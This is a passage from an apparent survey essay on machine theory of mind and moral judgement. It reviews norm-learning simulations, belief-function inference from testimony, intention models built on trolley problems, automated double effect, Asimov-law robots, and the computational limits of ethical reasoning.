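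With all five rules in force, the community's total rewards kept rising and few fields dried up, while without them the fields dried up quickly. When novices replaced agents that died, the ban on eating too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. A novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents that redrew their set of rules every ten steps often abandoned a duty halfway through, which left less for others to observe.

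In the most revealing experiment, three learners started with no established rules. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence that the rules existed, and the group gradually converged on a shared set. Many of these rules were "silly", meaning they served no purpose. Each agent assumed the others knew the rules, so it mistook their guesses for knowledge. Pluralistic ignorance can sustain itself in much the same way, but the people in Grace's office privately reject their rule, whereas these agents have no opinion about whether a rule is good.

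The agents estimate something closer to an empirical expectation than to a normative one. In this framework, a rule is in force if all agents comply with it at least a certain proportion of the time. The observer learns that people behave as if asking about sugar were compulsory, but could not tell from this if nobody thought it should be.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out punishment and approval, which would help distinguish rules from habits. But someone who is punished still has to work out why. If a colleague snaps at Grace after she sweetens his coffee, he may object to her not asking, to the sugar, or to being interrupted. *Why Was I Sanctioned?* (Lloyd and Lewis, 2025) argues that the answer depends on whose perspective the punished person takes, and outlines how to build this into a formal system for reasoning about expectations.

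### Learning from what people say

The simplest way to find out what someone believes is right is to listen to them. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) calls statements such as "you should not do that" normative testimony and offers a method for inferring a group's normative beliefs from them.

In Olson's example, you visit your friend Karli, who has moved to an island whose inhabitants are called the Flarps. In the library, she whispers that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, a barista called Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put his shoes on. What do the Flarps believe about shoes?

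Wearing shoes could be obligatory, optional or impermissible, and these three possible answers form the "frame". Karli's remark rules out "obligatory" but leaves the other two possible. Olson therefore uses belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They let an observer assign support to a set of answers without dividing it among them. Any remaining support goes to the whole frame and represents ignorance.

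A statement provides more support when the speaker is more likely to be sincere. Olson suggests that the hearer estimate this likelihood by asking how often she would state her true beliefs in the same situation. In a quiet library, she usually would, so Karli's remark gets 0.9. With an angry boss nearby, she might not, so Demarcus's gets 0.3.

Dempster's rule combines the two statements by multiplying the numbers for each pair of possibilities and assigning the product to the answers the two possibilities share.

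| | Karli is sincere (0.9) | Karli's remark tells us nothing (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus is sincere (0.3) | contradiction: 0.27 | obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus's remark tells us nothing (0.7) | optional or impermissible: 0.63 | no information: 0.07 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other products by 0.73 so that they add up to 1. Support for "optional or impermissible" is then 0.8631, support for "obligatory" is 0.0412, and ignorance is 0.0957. The *belief* in a claim is the support that directly favours it, here 0.8631. Its *plausibility* also includes support that is merely compatible with it, here 0.8631 + 0.0957 = 0.9588. Olson accepts a claim if the average of the two is at least 0.9, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. The average here is about 0.91, high enough to accept that the Flarps think shoes may be left off in public.

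It does not conclude that shoes are optional. Nothing favours "optional" over "impermissible", so the belief in "optional" alone is 0 and the average is only 0.48. This is sensible, since a visitor who knows only what Karli and Demarcus said should not assume that the Flarps tolerate shoes.

Olson prefers this method to Bayes' rule because the hearer has no good way to choose a prior for what strangers believe. The gap between belief and plausibility also shows how much the answer depends on missing information. Cuzzolin remarked that nobody had yet applied sets of probabilities to theory of mind, and Olson's intervals come close. But the method still needs a numerical estimate of each speaker's sincerity, which may be just as hard to justify as a prior. Olson acknowledges that an artificial agent, which has no experience of hiding its opinions from a boss, would need some substitute for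 that experience to make the estimate.

A further problem is that Olson's argument treats an agent's belief as the group's belief, which is why Karli and Demarcus contradict each other. But both could be sincere, because the Flarps might disagree about shoes. If two equally reliable speakers say opposite things, the model cautiously accepts neither claim, but it does not distinguish a divided group from a united one whose opinion is unknown. Olson also notes that the model attributes the belief to Flarps who have never said anything about shoes.

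The method allows for insincerity, but in cases of pluralistic ignorance it can still mistake public agreement for private belief. Suppose five of Grace's colleagues each say, with the boss listening, that one must always ask about sugar. The hearer gives each statement a weight of only 0.3. The belief that asking is obligatory is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and its plausibility is 1. The average is 0.92, so the hearer concludes that the office believes asking is obligatory. Five independent statements would justify this conclusion, but the same boss may have influenced all five. Doubting a speaker's sincerity also only makes the statement count for less, and never counts as evidence that the speaker privately believes the opposite. An anonymous vote would be far more informative, and Olson mentions the appeal of secret ballots for this reason.

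### Keeping up with changing rules

People also change their minds and add exceptions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a planner that tracks one person's norms as she revises them. Karli says, "Do not share my medical records." After getting married, she says that the assistant may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. The planner treats the later, narrower permission as an exception to the earlier ban. If she then forbids sharing any medical records, the new ban cancels the exception.

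A narrow ban limits a broader permission, regardless of which came first. If Karli allows the assistant to share her records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, it may share everything else with him. When a ban and a permission overlap but neither is narrower, the ban takes precedence. If she has also said "Do not upset my husband", the assistant may share her records only if doing so would not upset him. Where she has said nothing, the programmer chooses a default. It makes sense to assume that sharing private information is forbidden and that sitting down is allowed.

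Before carrying out a plan, the assistant checks whether Karli believes the action is permissible, and refuses if it can't show that she does. Norms therefore only restrict what the assistant does. If Karli says that the assistant *must* tell her children about her health, it treats this as permission and does not set out to tell them. Agents in the apple simulation, by contrast, do set out to fulfil their obligations.

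The researchers built the planner into a chatbot and tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering the different kinds of conflict. In one, a user called Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids the chatbot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer is "I can't say." The chatbot answered correctly in every dialogue. This shows that the program applies its rules reliably, at least for one kind of action and a narrow range of sentences. It is weaker evidence that the rules capture what people mean, since Plato may well have intended his remark about juice as an exception for Socrates. Olson and colleagues describe the step from what Karli says to what she believes as an estimate.

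### Seeing a rule through someone else's values

A person may also have views on rules that don't exist yet, and anyone who wants to propose one needs to predict them. Montes (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, does this by having an agent evaluate the rule by another agent's values. A value, such as equality or achievement, becomes a function that gives each possible outcome a score from −1 to 1. The agent predicts how likely each outcome would be under the proposed rule, then computes:

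alignment = Σ P(outcome) × score(outcome)

To estimate how Bob would see the rule, Alice temporarily replaces her beliefs with those she attributes to him and her scoring functions with his, then repeats the evaluation.

In the example, Alice and Bob are fishing and both want the better of two spots. By default, they may fight over it. One proposed rule gives the spot to whoever gets there first. Under another, Alice announces where she will fish and is entitled to that spot if she goes there. Alice measures achievement by her own catch, but she thinks Bob measures it by how much more he catches than she does. She also thinks he has a stricter idea of equality. The table gives the total scores for five values: equality, achievement, power, benevolence and conformity.

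| Rule | Alice's own score | Alice's estimate of Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with possible fights | 1.09 | −0.57 |
| First to arrive | 0.09 | −0.73 |
| Alice announces first | 3.84 | 0.13 |

Montes concludes that Alice should propose the announcement rule, which she likes best and believes Bob would also prefer. That conclusion depends on giving all five values equal weight. Under the rule, Bob scores −0.87 for achievement, because he would usually get the worse spot, but 1 for benevolence, because nobody would fight. If he cared twice as much about achievement, his totals would be −0.48 for the default, −0.54 for first to arrive and −0.74 for the announcement rule. He would then prefer the default, despite the risk of a fight, and Alice's proposal would fail. Montes accepts that people may weigh values differently and that the result depends on how accurately Alice estimates Bob's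 beliefs and values. In the example, the programmer supplies these estimates, so Alice does not infer them from Bob's behaviour.

The method can also nest perspectives to any depth, so Alice can estimate what Bob thinks she thinks of a rule. This makes it the only one of these designs that could readily represent pluralistic ignorance. An observer could assign each person in Grace's office a low score for the rule about sugar and a high estimate of everyone else's score. Evidence for those numbers would be hard to find when all ten people behave as if they supported the rule.

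### What these attributions are good for

A model might learn that the Flarps think shoes may be left off, that Karli forbids sharing her records, or that Bob would support a fishing rule. Each of these is a claim about what other people believe is wrong, permitted or required. The apple simulation supports only the weaker claim that agents act as if they held such beliefs. If the Flarps thought murder was acceptable, a good model would infer that too, so Olson treats adopting a norm as a separate problem from learning it.

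Such claims are still very useful for predicting behaviour. A visitor who knows what the Flarps think can predict that nobody will complain if she goes barefoot. It often doesn't matter whether the belief is sincere. The ten people in Grace's office will frown at someone who doesn't ask about sugar, whatever they privately think, so a model that is right about their normative expectations will predict their behaviour better than one that is right only about their private opinions.

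Knowing the rules also helps people coordinate. The simulated agents kept their river clean because each could rely on the others to do their part. Even an arbitrary rule can help, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Persuasion requires more precise knowledge. If the people in the office sincerely believe in asking, someone who wants to abolish the rule has to convince them that it is pointless. If the problem is pluralistic ignorance, they already agree with her, and she needs to show them the results of an anonymous survey. This may not be enough. Students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, but campaigns that tell them the true amount have had mixed results at best. A manager who likes the rule could use the same knowledge to preserve it, by keeping the ten from finding out what the others think.

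## Using inferred mental states to judge whether an act was permissible

Knowing what people in an office believe is right lets a manager predict whom they will blame. To judge Grace, an observer also needs a rule and a way to apply it to her state of mind. Suppose somebody has already chosen the rule. In the example of the jar labelled "toxic", the Bayesian model gave a 37% chance that Grace believed the powder was poison when she stirred it in. Whether she did wrong then depends on the rule's criteria.

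### Three rules for the same numbers

A rule might forbid people from serving a powder they believe is poison. Because the rule depends on belief rather than knowledge, it applies even if the belief is mistaken. There is a 37% chance that Grace broke this rule.

A rule against recklessness forbids serving a powder that one realises might well be poison. Grace could have broken this rule while believing the powder was sugar. Suppose that in half of the cases where she believed this, she had read the label and decided it was probably a joke. That adds 31 percentage points, so the chance that she broke the rule is about 69%.

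A rule about outcomes forbids serving a powder that is in fact poison. An observer can apply it by having the powder tested, without any theory of mind.

| Rule | Chance Grace broke it if the powder was poison | Chance Grace broke it if the powder was sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 37% | 37% |
| Recklessness | 69% | 69% |
| Outcome | 100% | 0% |

If the observer condemns Grace whenever she more likely than not broke the rule being applied, the observer will excuse her under the knowledge rule and condemn her under the recklessness rule. Under the outcome rule, the observer will condemn her only if the powder was poison.

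The verdicts depend on using "more likely than not" as the threshold. If condemning an innocent person is k times as bad as excusing a guilty one, the observer should condemn only when the probability of guilt is above k/(k + 1). The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With k at 10, the threshold is 91%, and neither 37% nor 69% is enough to condemn. But somebody deciding whether to knock the cup out of Grace's hand should act on a probability much lower than 37%, because spilling a coffee does little harm.

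The 37% measures the observer's uncertainty about what Grace believed, not her own uncertainty. If Grace herself had thought there was a 37% chance of poison, she would not have believed it was poison, but she would have been reckless. The Bayesian example could not represent this state of mind because it allowed her only two beliefs, "sugar" and "poison". To apply a rule about recklessness, a designer needs a model that includes degrees of belief, or at least whether the agent noticed the risk.

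Some standards also depend on the other person's mind. Kupfer and colleagues note that moral evaluation depends partly on whether the recipient consented and can suffer. Under all three rules, the verdict on Grace would be the same even if her friend had known about the label and asked to try the powder anyway.

### Asking which effects the plan depended on

These rules also don't take into account what Grace was trying to achieve. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) extended inverse planning to intentions, which earlier models of this kind had left out. They tested the model on trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill some people unless somebody diverts or stops it.

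Suppose the trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. The model represents his choice as an influence diagram, a chart that links his decision to its effects and to how much he values them. The five survivors are worth 5 to him and the one death −1, and taking any action subtracts a small amount. The model first finds the plan with the highest expected utility, which is to throw the switch. It then deletes effects from the diagram and works out the best plan again. A set of effects counts as intended if deleting it changes the plan and deleting any smaller part of it would not.

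If the model deletes the death of the man on the side track, Hank still throws the switch, so the death is a side effect. If it deletes the effects on the five people, Hank has no reason to throw the switch, so he intended to save them.

In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will still hit them unless the man's body stops it. Hank's plan now works only if the trolley hits the man. It does not require the man to die, since Hank would do the same if the man survived the collision. The model therefore infers that Hank intends to hit the man but not to kill him. This could explain why people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the ordinary side track, even though the same number of people die.

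But separating the collision from the death also lets wrongdoers excuse themselves by saying they didn't intend the death. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it needs his body on the track but doesn't need him to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists this "problem of closeness" among the standard criticisms of rules about intention. A modeller can avoid it by counting the collision itself as a harm, but the test for intention doesn't require this.

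The model evaluates whole plans because a single action can be misleading. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Hank sends the trolley towards five people when he throws the first switch, but if he intends to throw the second as well, his plan kills nobody.

### From intention to permissibility

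An observer usually doesn't know how Hank values the people on the tracks, so the model generates many possible Hanks. Most want everybody to live, some want the people on a particular track dead, and a few want as many deaths as possible. Some follow a norm of putting loved ones first, and for them a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. The model works out what each possible Hank would do and keeps only those who would throw the switch. The probability that the real Hank intends harm is the proportion of the remaining Hanks who do.

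Three formulas turn this probability into a judgement of permissibility between 0 and 1:

from intention = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (0.3 − P(harm intended))))

from lives = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))

permissibility = 0.8 × from intention + 0.2 × from lives

Suppose Hank saves five people at the cost of one, and the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that he did it in order to kill. The intention formula gives 0.80, the lives formula gives 0.77, and permissibility is 0.80. Now suppose that he sacrifices five people to save one stranger, and that the chance he wanted to kill is 80%. The two formulas give 0.03 and 0.23, and permissibility falls to 0.07. (The probabilities of intended harm are invented, but the other numbers in the formulas come from the paper.)

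Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the ordinary side-track case. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. In every story analysed, Hank threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to save those on the main track. They also rated whether he seemed to value all lives equally or only loved ones. The model's predictions correlated with their average answers at 0.97.

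Participants judged it highly impermissible for Hank to kill two strangers to save one, and tended to infer that he wanted to kill them. When the person he saved was his brother, they inferred that he was putting his family first, and judged the killings much more leniently. Attributing a norm to Hank therefore changed how permissible they found his act, and the model reproduces this effect.

The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the model has five adjustable parameters, plus constants in the curves of the first two formulas, and all the data come from variations on a single story. A version with three of the five parameters did almost as well, at 0.95, so the fit doesn't depend on all five. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked the model on the loop case only against the published finding that people judge that case more harshly, and they left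 the two-switch case for future experiments.

We can also apply the formulas to Grace. The relevant probability is now 24%, the chance that she both wanted to harm her friend and believed the powder was poison. The other 13 percentage points of the 37% are the chance that she meant well, believed it was poison, and added it by accident. If the friend dies, the intention formula gives 0.60, the lives formula gives 0.43, and permissibility is 0.57. This is the predicted proportion of people who would call her act permissible, using weights that came from answers about trolleys. The 0.8 weight on intention reflects how much those participants seemed to care about it. Anyone who wants to use the model to judge whether an act was permissible has to defend that weight or choose another.

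### Double effect as a series of tests

A designer can instead take the standard from moral philosophy and write it into the program. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) translates the doctrine into a formal logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus.

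The "event calculus" part of the logic describes how actions start and end states of the world, such as a trolley being on a track. The logic adds operators for mental states and obligations. B(Grace, noon, φ) means that Grace believes at noon that φ is true, where φ can be any statement, including one about somebody else's beliefs. K, D and I work in the same way for knowledge, desire and intention. O(Grace, noon, σ, φ) means that in situation σ, Grace ought at noon to make φ true.

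Mental states need special operators because ordinary logic allows one to swap two names for the same thing. Suppose the powder in a jar is arsenic, and Grace knows she is serving the powder from the jar but not that it is arsenic. If "knows" behaved like an ordinary relation, it would follow that she knows she is serving arsenic. The calculus blocks this inference, which would lead a system to classify every accidental poisoning as murder.

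Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested two trolley cases. In each, a trolley is about to kill two people. In the first case, the agent can divert it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the second, the agent can push one person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1. The table gives the tests in words.

| Clause of the doctrine | What the program checks | Throwing the switch | Pushing the person |
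|---|---|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden in itself | It cannot prove that the act is forbidden | passes | passes |
| The good sufficiently outweighs the bad | The total utility of the effects is above 0.5 | passes | passes |
| The agent intends something good | It can prove that the agent intends a good effect | passes | passes |
| The agent intends nothing bad | It cannot prove that the agent intends a bad effect | passes | passes |
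| The harm is not a means to the good | The good effect does not depend on the person harmed | passes | fails |

For the last test, the program deletes every statement that mentions the person who would die, then checks whether the other two still survive. Throwing the switch would save them even if the side track were empty, but in the pushing case they would die without someone to stop the trolley. With fewer than 40 statements describing each case, the whole check took no more than about three seconds.

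This test removes the person, so it does not separate the collision from the death as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model does, and the pusher cannot argue that only the body was necessary. But the test is crude. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, someone hits a window with a bat. If we delete the bat and the window to check whether the blow was a means to breaking the window, there is no window left to break.

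The doctrine also requires that the agent prefer not to be in the situation at all. The program leaves out this clause because checking it would require reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

### What the logic needs to know about the agent

In the trolley cases, the researchers stated that the agent ought to save the two people. The program then derived that the agent intends to save them, using a rule that people who know their situation and correctly believe they have an obligation intend to fulfil it. The calculus does not infer intentions from behaviour. This is a reasonable way to design a well-behaved robot but a poor way to read human minds, since people often believe they ought to do something and don't intend to do it. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports that researchers have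 used the same calculus to model akrasia, which means giving in to temptation against one's own moral principles.

One also cannot infer an agent's intentions from its utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require any system under examination to reveal its intentions and the prohibitions it recognises. They consider it impossible to verify a system that shows only its behaviour. One could ask such a system what it intends, but would then have to trust its answer.

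They illustrate the need for intentions with two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both hit the dog. On their account, the car that intends to kill dogs violates the doctrine, while the other complies with it.

I think this example counts against the doctrine as a guide to action, because the second car's only alternative was to hit the human.

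If liking to kill dogs makes it impermissible to hit the dog, the car seems to have no permissible option, or only a worse one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that intentions usually matter for what we think of an agent, and much less for whether the act was permissible. If Hank throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track, he still saves five people. We may think he is a terrible person without wishing he had left the switch alone. On this view, a designer should use inferred intentions to decide whom to trust or blame, but choose between actions on some other basis.

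Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's calculus also has no probabilities, so it cannot use the 37% directly. Suppose the evidence shows only that Grace probably meant well. The calculus cannot prove that she intended harm, so she passes the test for harmful intent. But it also cannot prove that she intended anything good, so she fails the test for a good intention, and the doctrine does not permit her act. The agent therefore gets the benefit of the doubt only when a test requires that something cannot be proved. *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a system for handling uncertainty in this family of logics, which would let a designer set the burden of proof more precisely.

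More recent designs can use a different default. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first test allows any action that the program can't prove is forbidden, while Olson and colleagues' 2026 planner rejects any action that it can't show Karli permits.

### A robot that simulates what will happen

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a robot that simulates the outcome of each of several actions and scores the results, rather than using formal proofs. The simulation theory holds that people think by running through actions and perceptions in their heads.

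The standard is the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless an order conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Vanderelst and Winfield chose these laws to demonstrate the method and do not defend them as the right ones.

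They used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two tables, A and B, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The other robot had an "ethical layer", a separate program that checks the actions its ordinary controller proposes. About once a second, it went through these steps:

1. It guessed which table the "human" was heading for by checking which one was closer to the direction of the human's gaze.
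2. It listed up to five places to go, namely the two tables and three points along the human's expected path, and dropped any that it couldn't reach before the human did.
3. For each place, it simulated both of them walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other.
4. It scored where each of them would end up, and preferred the place with the highest score.

Safety depends on the final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

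safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Somebody who ends up at the table has a safety of 0.08, and somebody half a metre away has 0.92. If an action would leave the human's safety at 0.75 or less, the action's score is the human's safety alone. Otherwise, the score is the robot's own safety, plus 0.75 if it obeys an order or minus 0.75 if it disobeys one.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the same program, changing only the goals, the orders and which table was dangerous.

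| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot's initial goal is B, which is dangerous. The human stands still and says nothing. | It went to A instead. |
| The same, but the human orders it to go to B. | It went to B. |
| The human walks towards A, which is dangerous. | It blocked the human's path, then went on to B. |
| The same, but the human has ordered the robot to go to B. | It blocked the human's path first, then obeyed. |

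In the second experiment, the robot scores about 0.83 for obeying (0.08 for its own safety plus 0.75) and about 0.25 for disobeying. In the fourth, going straight to B scores only 0.08, because the human would reach the dangerous table. Blocking the human's path scores up to 0.25, so the robot disobeys until the human has stopped. In the third, the robot came closer to the danger than the human did.

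These experiments show that a simple score can put the three laws in the right order, but they are a very easy test. The robot could walk more than twice as fast as the human, only one human was ever in danger, and no situation forced the robot to choose between two people.

The robot also does very little mind reading. It infers where the human is going and assumes that the human wants it to obey orders, but it doesn't represent what the human believes. It would therefore treat a person who doesn't know that table A is dangerous the same as a firefighter who knows and is going there on purpose. In Grace's kitchen, it would take away the cup whether she intended murder or had misread the label. That is the right response to a cup of poison, but the robot could not judge whether Grace deserved blame.

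In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield answered the title's question with "not very". He called the robot an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow its programmers' rules and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He still thought that it reasons about ethics in a limited sense, since it predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

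### Noticing that a rule applies

The researchers gave the robot the information that a table was dangerous. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise drew the influence diagrams by hand, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the statements describing each trolley case. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) argues that a system that applies its moral rule perfectly can still behave badly if it fails to recognize a situation where the rule applies.

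He imagines a robot in a room full of towers made from soda cans. Its one moral rule is never to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody else, so the robot refuses when told to knock it down. But if it is told to turn until it faces the red tower and then go straight, it drives through the tower, because nobody has programmed it to work out what going straight would do.

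The programmer can add that consequence, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. The list of possible consequences grows with each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting towers. If the robot has rules for all of them, it may spend so long checking them that it never acts. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without going through all the ones that don't.

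The operator can also lie. Briggs's next robot believes whatever it hears, so the operator tells it that its sensor is broken and the red tower is green. An improved robot trusts its sensors, so the operator tells it that the owner has given him the tower. A third robot stops believing anybody who has given it a forbidden order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which, because it won't believe them even after they apologize.

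To tell the two apart, the robot has to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises the command will destroy the tower, and wants to go ahead anyway. Briggs suggests the robot could say, "But if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower", and see how the operator reacts. So the robot needs theory of mind before it reaches any verdict, because it affects which facts the robot should accept. A kitchen robot with a rule against poisoning people would also need it if Grace asked for "the sugar" and pointed to the jar labelled "toxic".

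Briggs thinks nothing in principle prevents a solution. He discusses partial remedies that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. In one, a robot that learns it has acted wrongly increases a "guilt" counter and behaves more cautiously from then on, even if it can't tell which rule or circumstance was at fault. In another, a human can override the robot's moral check but must leave a record of who did so.

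Simulation helps with the first soda-can problem. A robot like Vanderelst and Winfield's could simulate going straight and predict that the red tower would fall, without needing a separate rule for every command. It would still have to know that a fallen tower matters and whose tower it was. Language models have also weakened the objection since 2012, because they have learned many ordinary consequences without anyone listing them. It is much less clear that they solve the problem of the lying operator, who can give a model false information as easily as he gave it to the robot.

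Another response is to restrict the setting. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) argues for developing moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate. A robot that works only in one hospital pharmacy meets fewer kinds of moral question than one that goes anywhere, and its designers can study the questions that come up there. This makes the frame problem smaller, although a pharmacy worker could still lie in a way the designers did not foresee.

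### How much computation a verdict takes

Even a system that knows all the relevant facts may not have time to work out what follows from them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how quickly the required computation grows for machines that predict consequences, follow rules or learn from experience.

Suppose an agent wants the plan with the best consequences, and the value of an action can depend on which other actions the agent takes. With four possible actions, there are 15 combinations to compare, or 64 plans if the order matters. With ten actions, there are 1,023 combinations and nearly ten million ordered plans. With 30 actions, there are more than a billion combinations, even ignoring order.

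Inferring mental states has a similar problem. The table for Grace had four rows because it covered two questions, what she wanted and what she believed. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of rows, so 20 questions would produce more than a million. Clever methods can often avoid checking every row, but exact Bayesian inference in networks of arbitrary shape is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody expects to solve quickly in every case. Even approximate inference is NP-hard in general. Some problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every instance, however long it runs. One is finding the best policy over an unlimited future when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

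The difficulty also depends on the moral principle. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) works out how hard it is to check a finished plan against several principles. If the principle only forbids actions that are bad in themselves, the program checks each action once, so the time grows in proportion to the plan's length.

Double effect is much harder to check, because the program has to find out whether a harm was a means to the goal. Suppose a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that somebody can see an object. If the program deletes the light from only one of them, the person can still see the object, so it has to delete both to show that the light was necessary. In a long plan, the program may have to try a huge number of combinations of deletions. Lindner and colleagues criticise Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's sketch of double effect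 for planning programs for ignoring causes that work in combination.

Utilitarianism and Asimov's first law are harder still to apply, because the program has to consider what other plans could have achieved. Utilitarianism here requires the plan with the best final result. Lindner and colleagues interpret Asimov's law strictly, so that a plan is wrong if any harm in its final state could have been avoided by another plan. This makes every option in the trolley problem wrong. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot would still choose something in such a case, because it compares scores and does not need any option to be permissible.

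These results are for the worst case. Stenseke acknowledges that a problem with few options may be easy in practice, and that many networks have a structure that makes inference fast. In a chain where each variable depends only on the one before it, for example, the work grows roughly in proportion to the chain's length. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot never considers more than five destinations, and they cite evidence that people also compare only two or three strategies at a time. People face the same computational limits, so the objection gives no reason to think that a machine must judge worse than they do.

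One can also separate the standard from the method for meeting it. Stenseke notes that classical utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a criterion of right action and did not expect anybody to calculate with it before every decision. The best plan may be the right one even if nobody can find it. A machine could then follow simpler rules that usually lead to good results.

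These replies defend imperfect machines, the only kind anyone could build, but someone then has to decide how imperfect a machine may be. A network simple enough for fast inference may leave out a fact that matters, such as a colleague having told Grace that the label was a joke. An approximate method may guarantee an answer within a certain distance of the best one, but whether that distance is acceptable depends on the stakes. Stenseke adds that when a machine with limited resources causes harm, it can be hard to say whether it was incompetent or did something wrong. The robot in the arena could score five places to stand correctly and still fail to save the human because the only safe place was a sixth that it never considered.

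## Whether an ought can be derived from what people want

The systems that judged Grace and Hank all relied on an outside standard, drawn from Asimov's stories, moral philosophy or a survey about trolleys. A much better model of minds might not need one. A machine might be able to work out what people ought to do from an accurate account of what everybody values, how strongly and why.

### Predicting values that nobody has shown

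Such a machine would have to know about values that have never affected anyone's behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to act on that value. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. Statistics can sometimes fill such gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band, but they are much less useful for very personal situations or unprecedented catastrophes.

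De Font-Reaulx's solution is that values have a rational structure. People value many things only for what they expect to get from them. An observer can therefore infer one value from another, in the same way that Bayesian theory of mind infers a desire from an action. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. He calculates the value of an outcome o to a person as:

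V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. The impact is the difference she expects o to make to each other outcome x that she cares about. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and she dislikes the needle by 1. The vaccine is then worth −1 + 100 × 0.06 = 5 to her, so an observer who knows how she feels about the flu can predict that she will get it. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and the vaccine would be worth −1. (The numbers are invented.)

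An ordinary utility function would record only the 5. A machine that learned this function from Miriam's behaviour might conclude that she enjoys vaccinations, and it could not infer that she would also like her coughing colleague to stay at home.

The inference is less secure in the other direction, since Miriam may have wanted the vaccine because her employer requires it. The formula also leaves a lot to find out. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument mainly shows that we can predict the values people derive from more basic ones. If people value friendship, free speech and the survival of tigers for their own sake, the observer still has to learn each value separately.

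De Font-Reaulx treats people's values as psychological facts, without claiming that the values are right, and says that readers may substitute "desire" or "preference". At the end he raises the case of someone who smokes because he falsely believes that it is nearly harmless. Suppose the smoker values the pleasure at 10 and a serious illness at −1,000, and thinks smoking raises his risk of that illness by 0.1 percentage points. Given his beliefs, smoking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to him. If the true increase is 20 percentage points, it is worth 10 − 200 = −190. A good model could calculate both numbers, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open which one a machine should act on.

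### The argument from "is" to "ought"

The smoker's case suggests a general objection:

1. A theory of mind produces only descriptive claims, about what people believe, want and intend.
2. No claim about what anyone ought to do follows from purely descriptive premises.
3. Therefore, no theory of mind produces such a claim on its own.

The first premise is true almost by definition. An observer may need norms of rationality to interpret Miriam, but the interpretation is still a claim about her mind. The second premise is more controversial.

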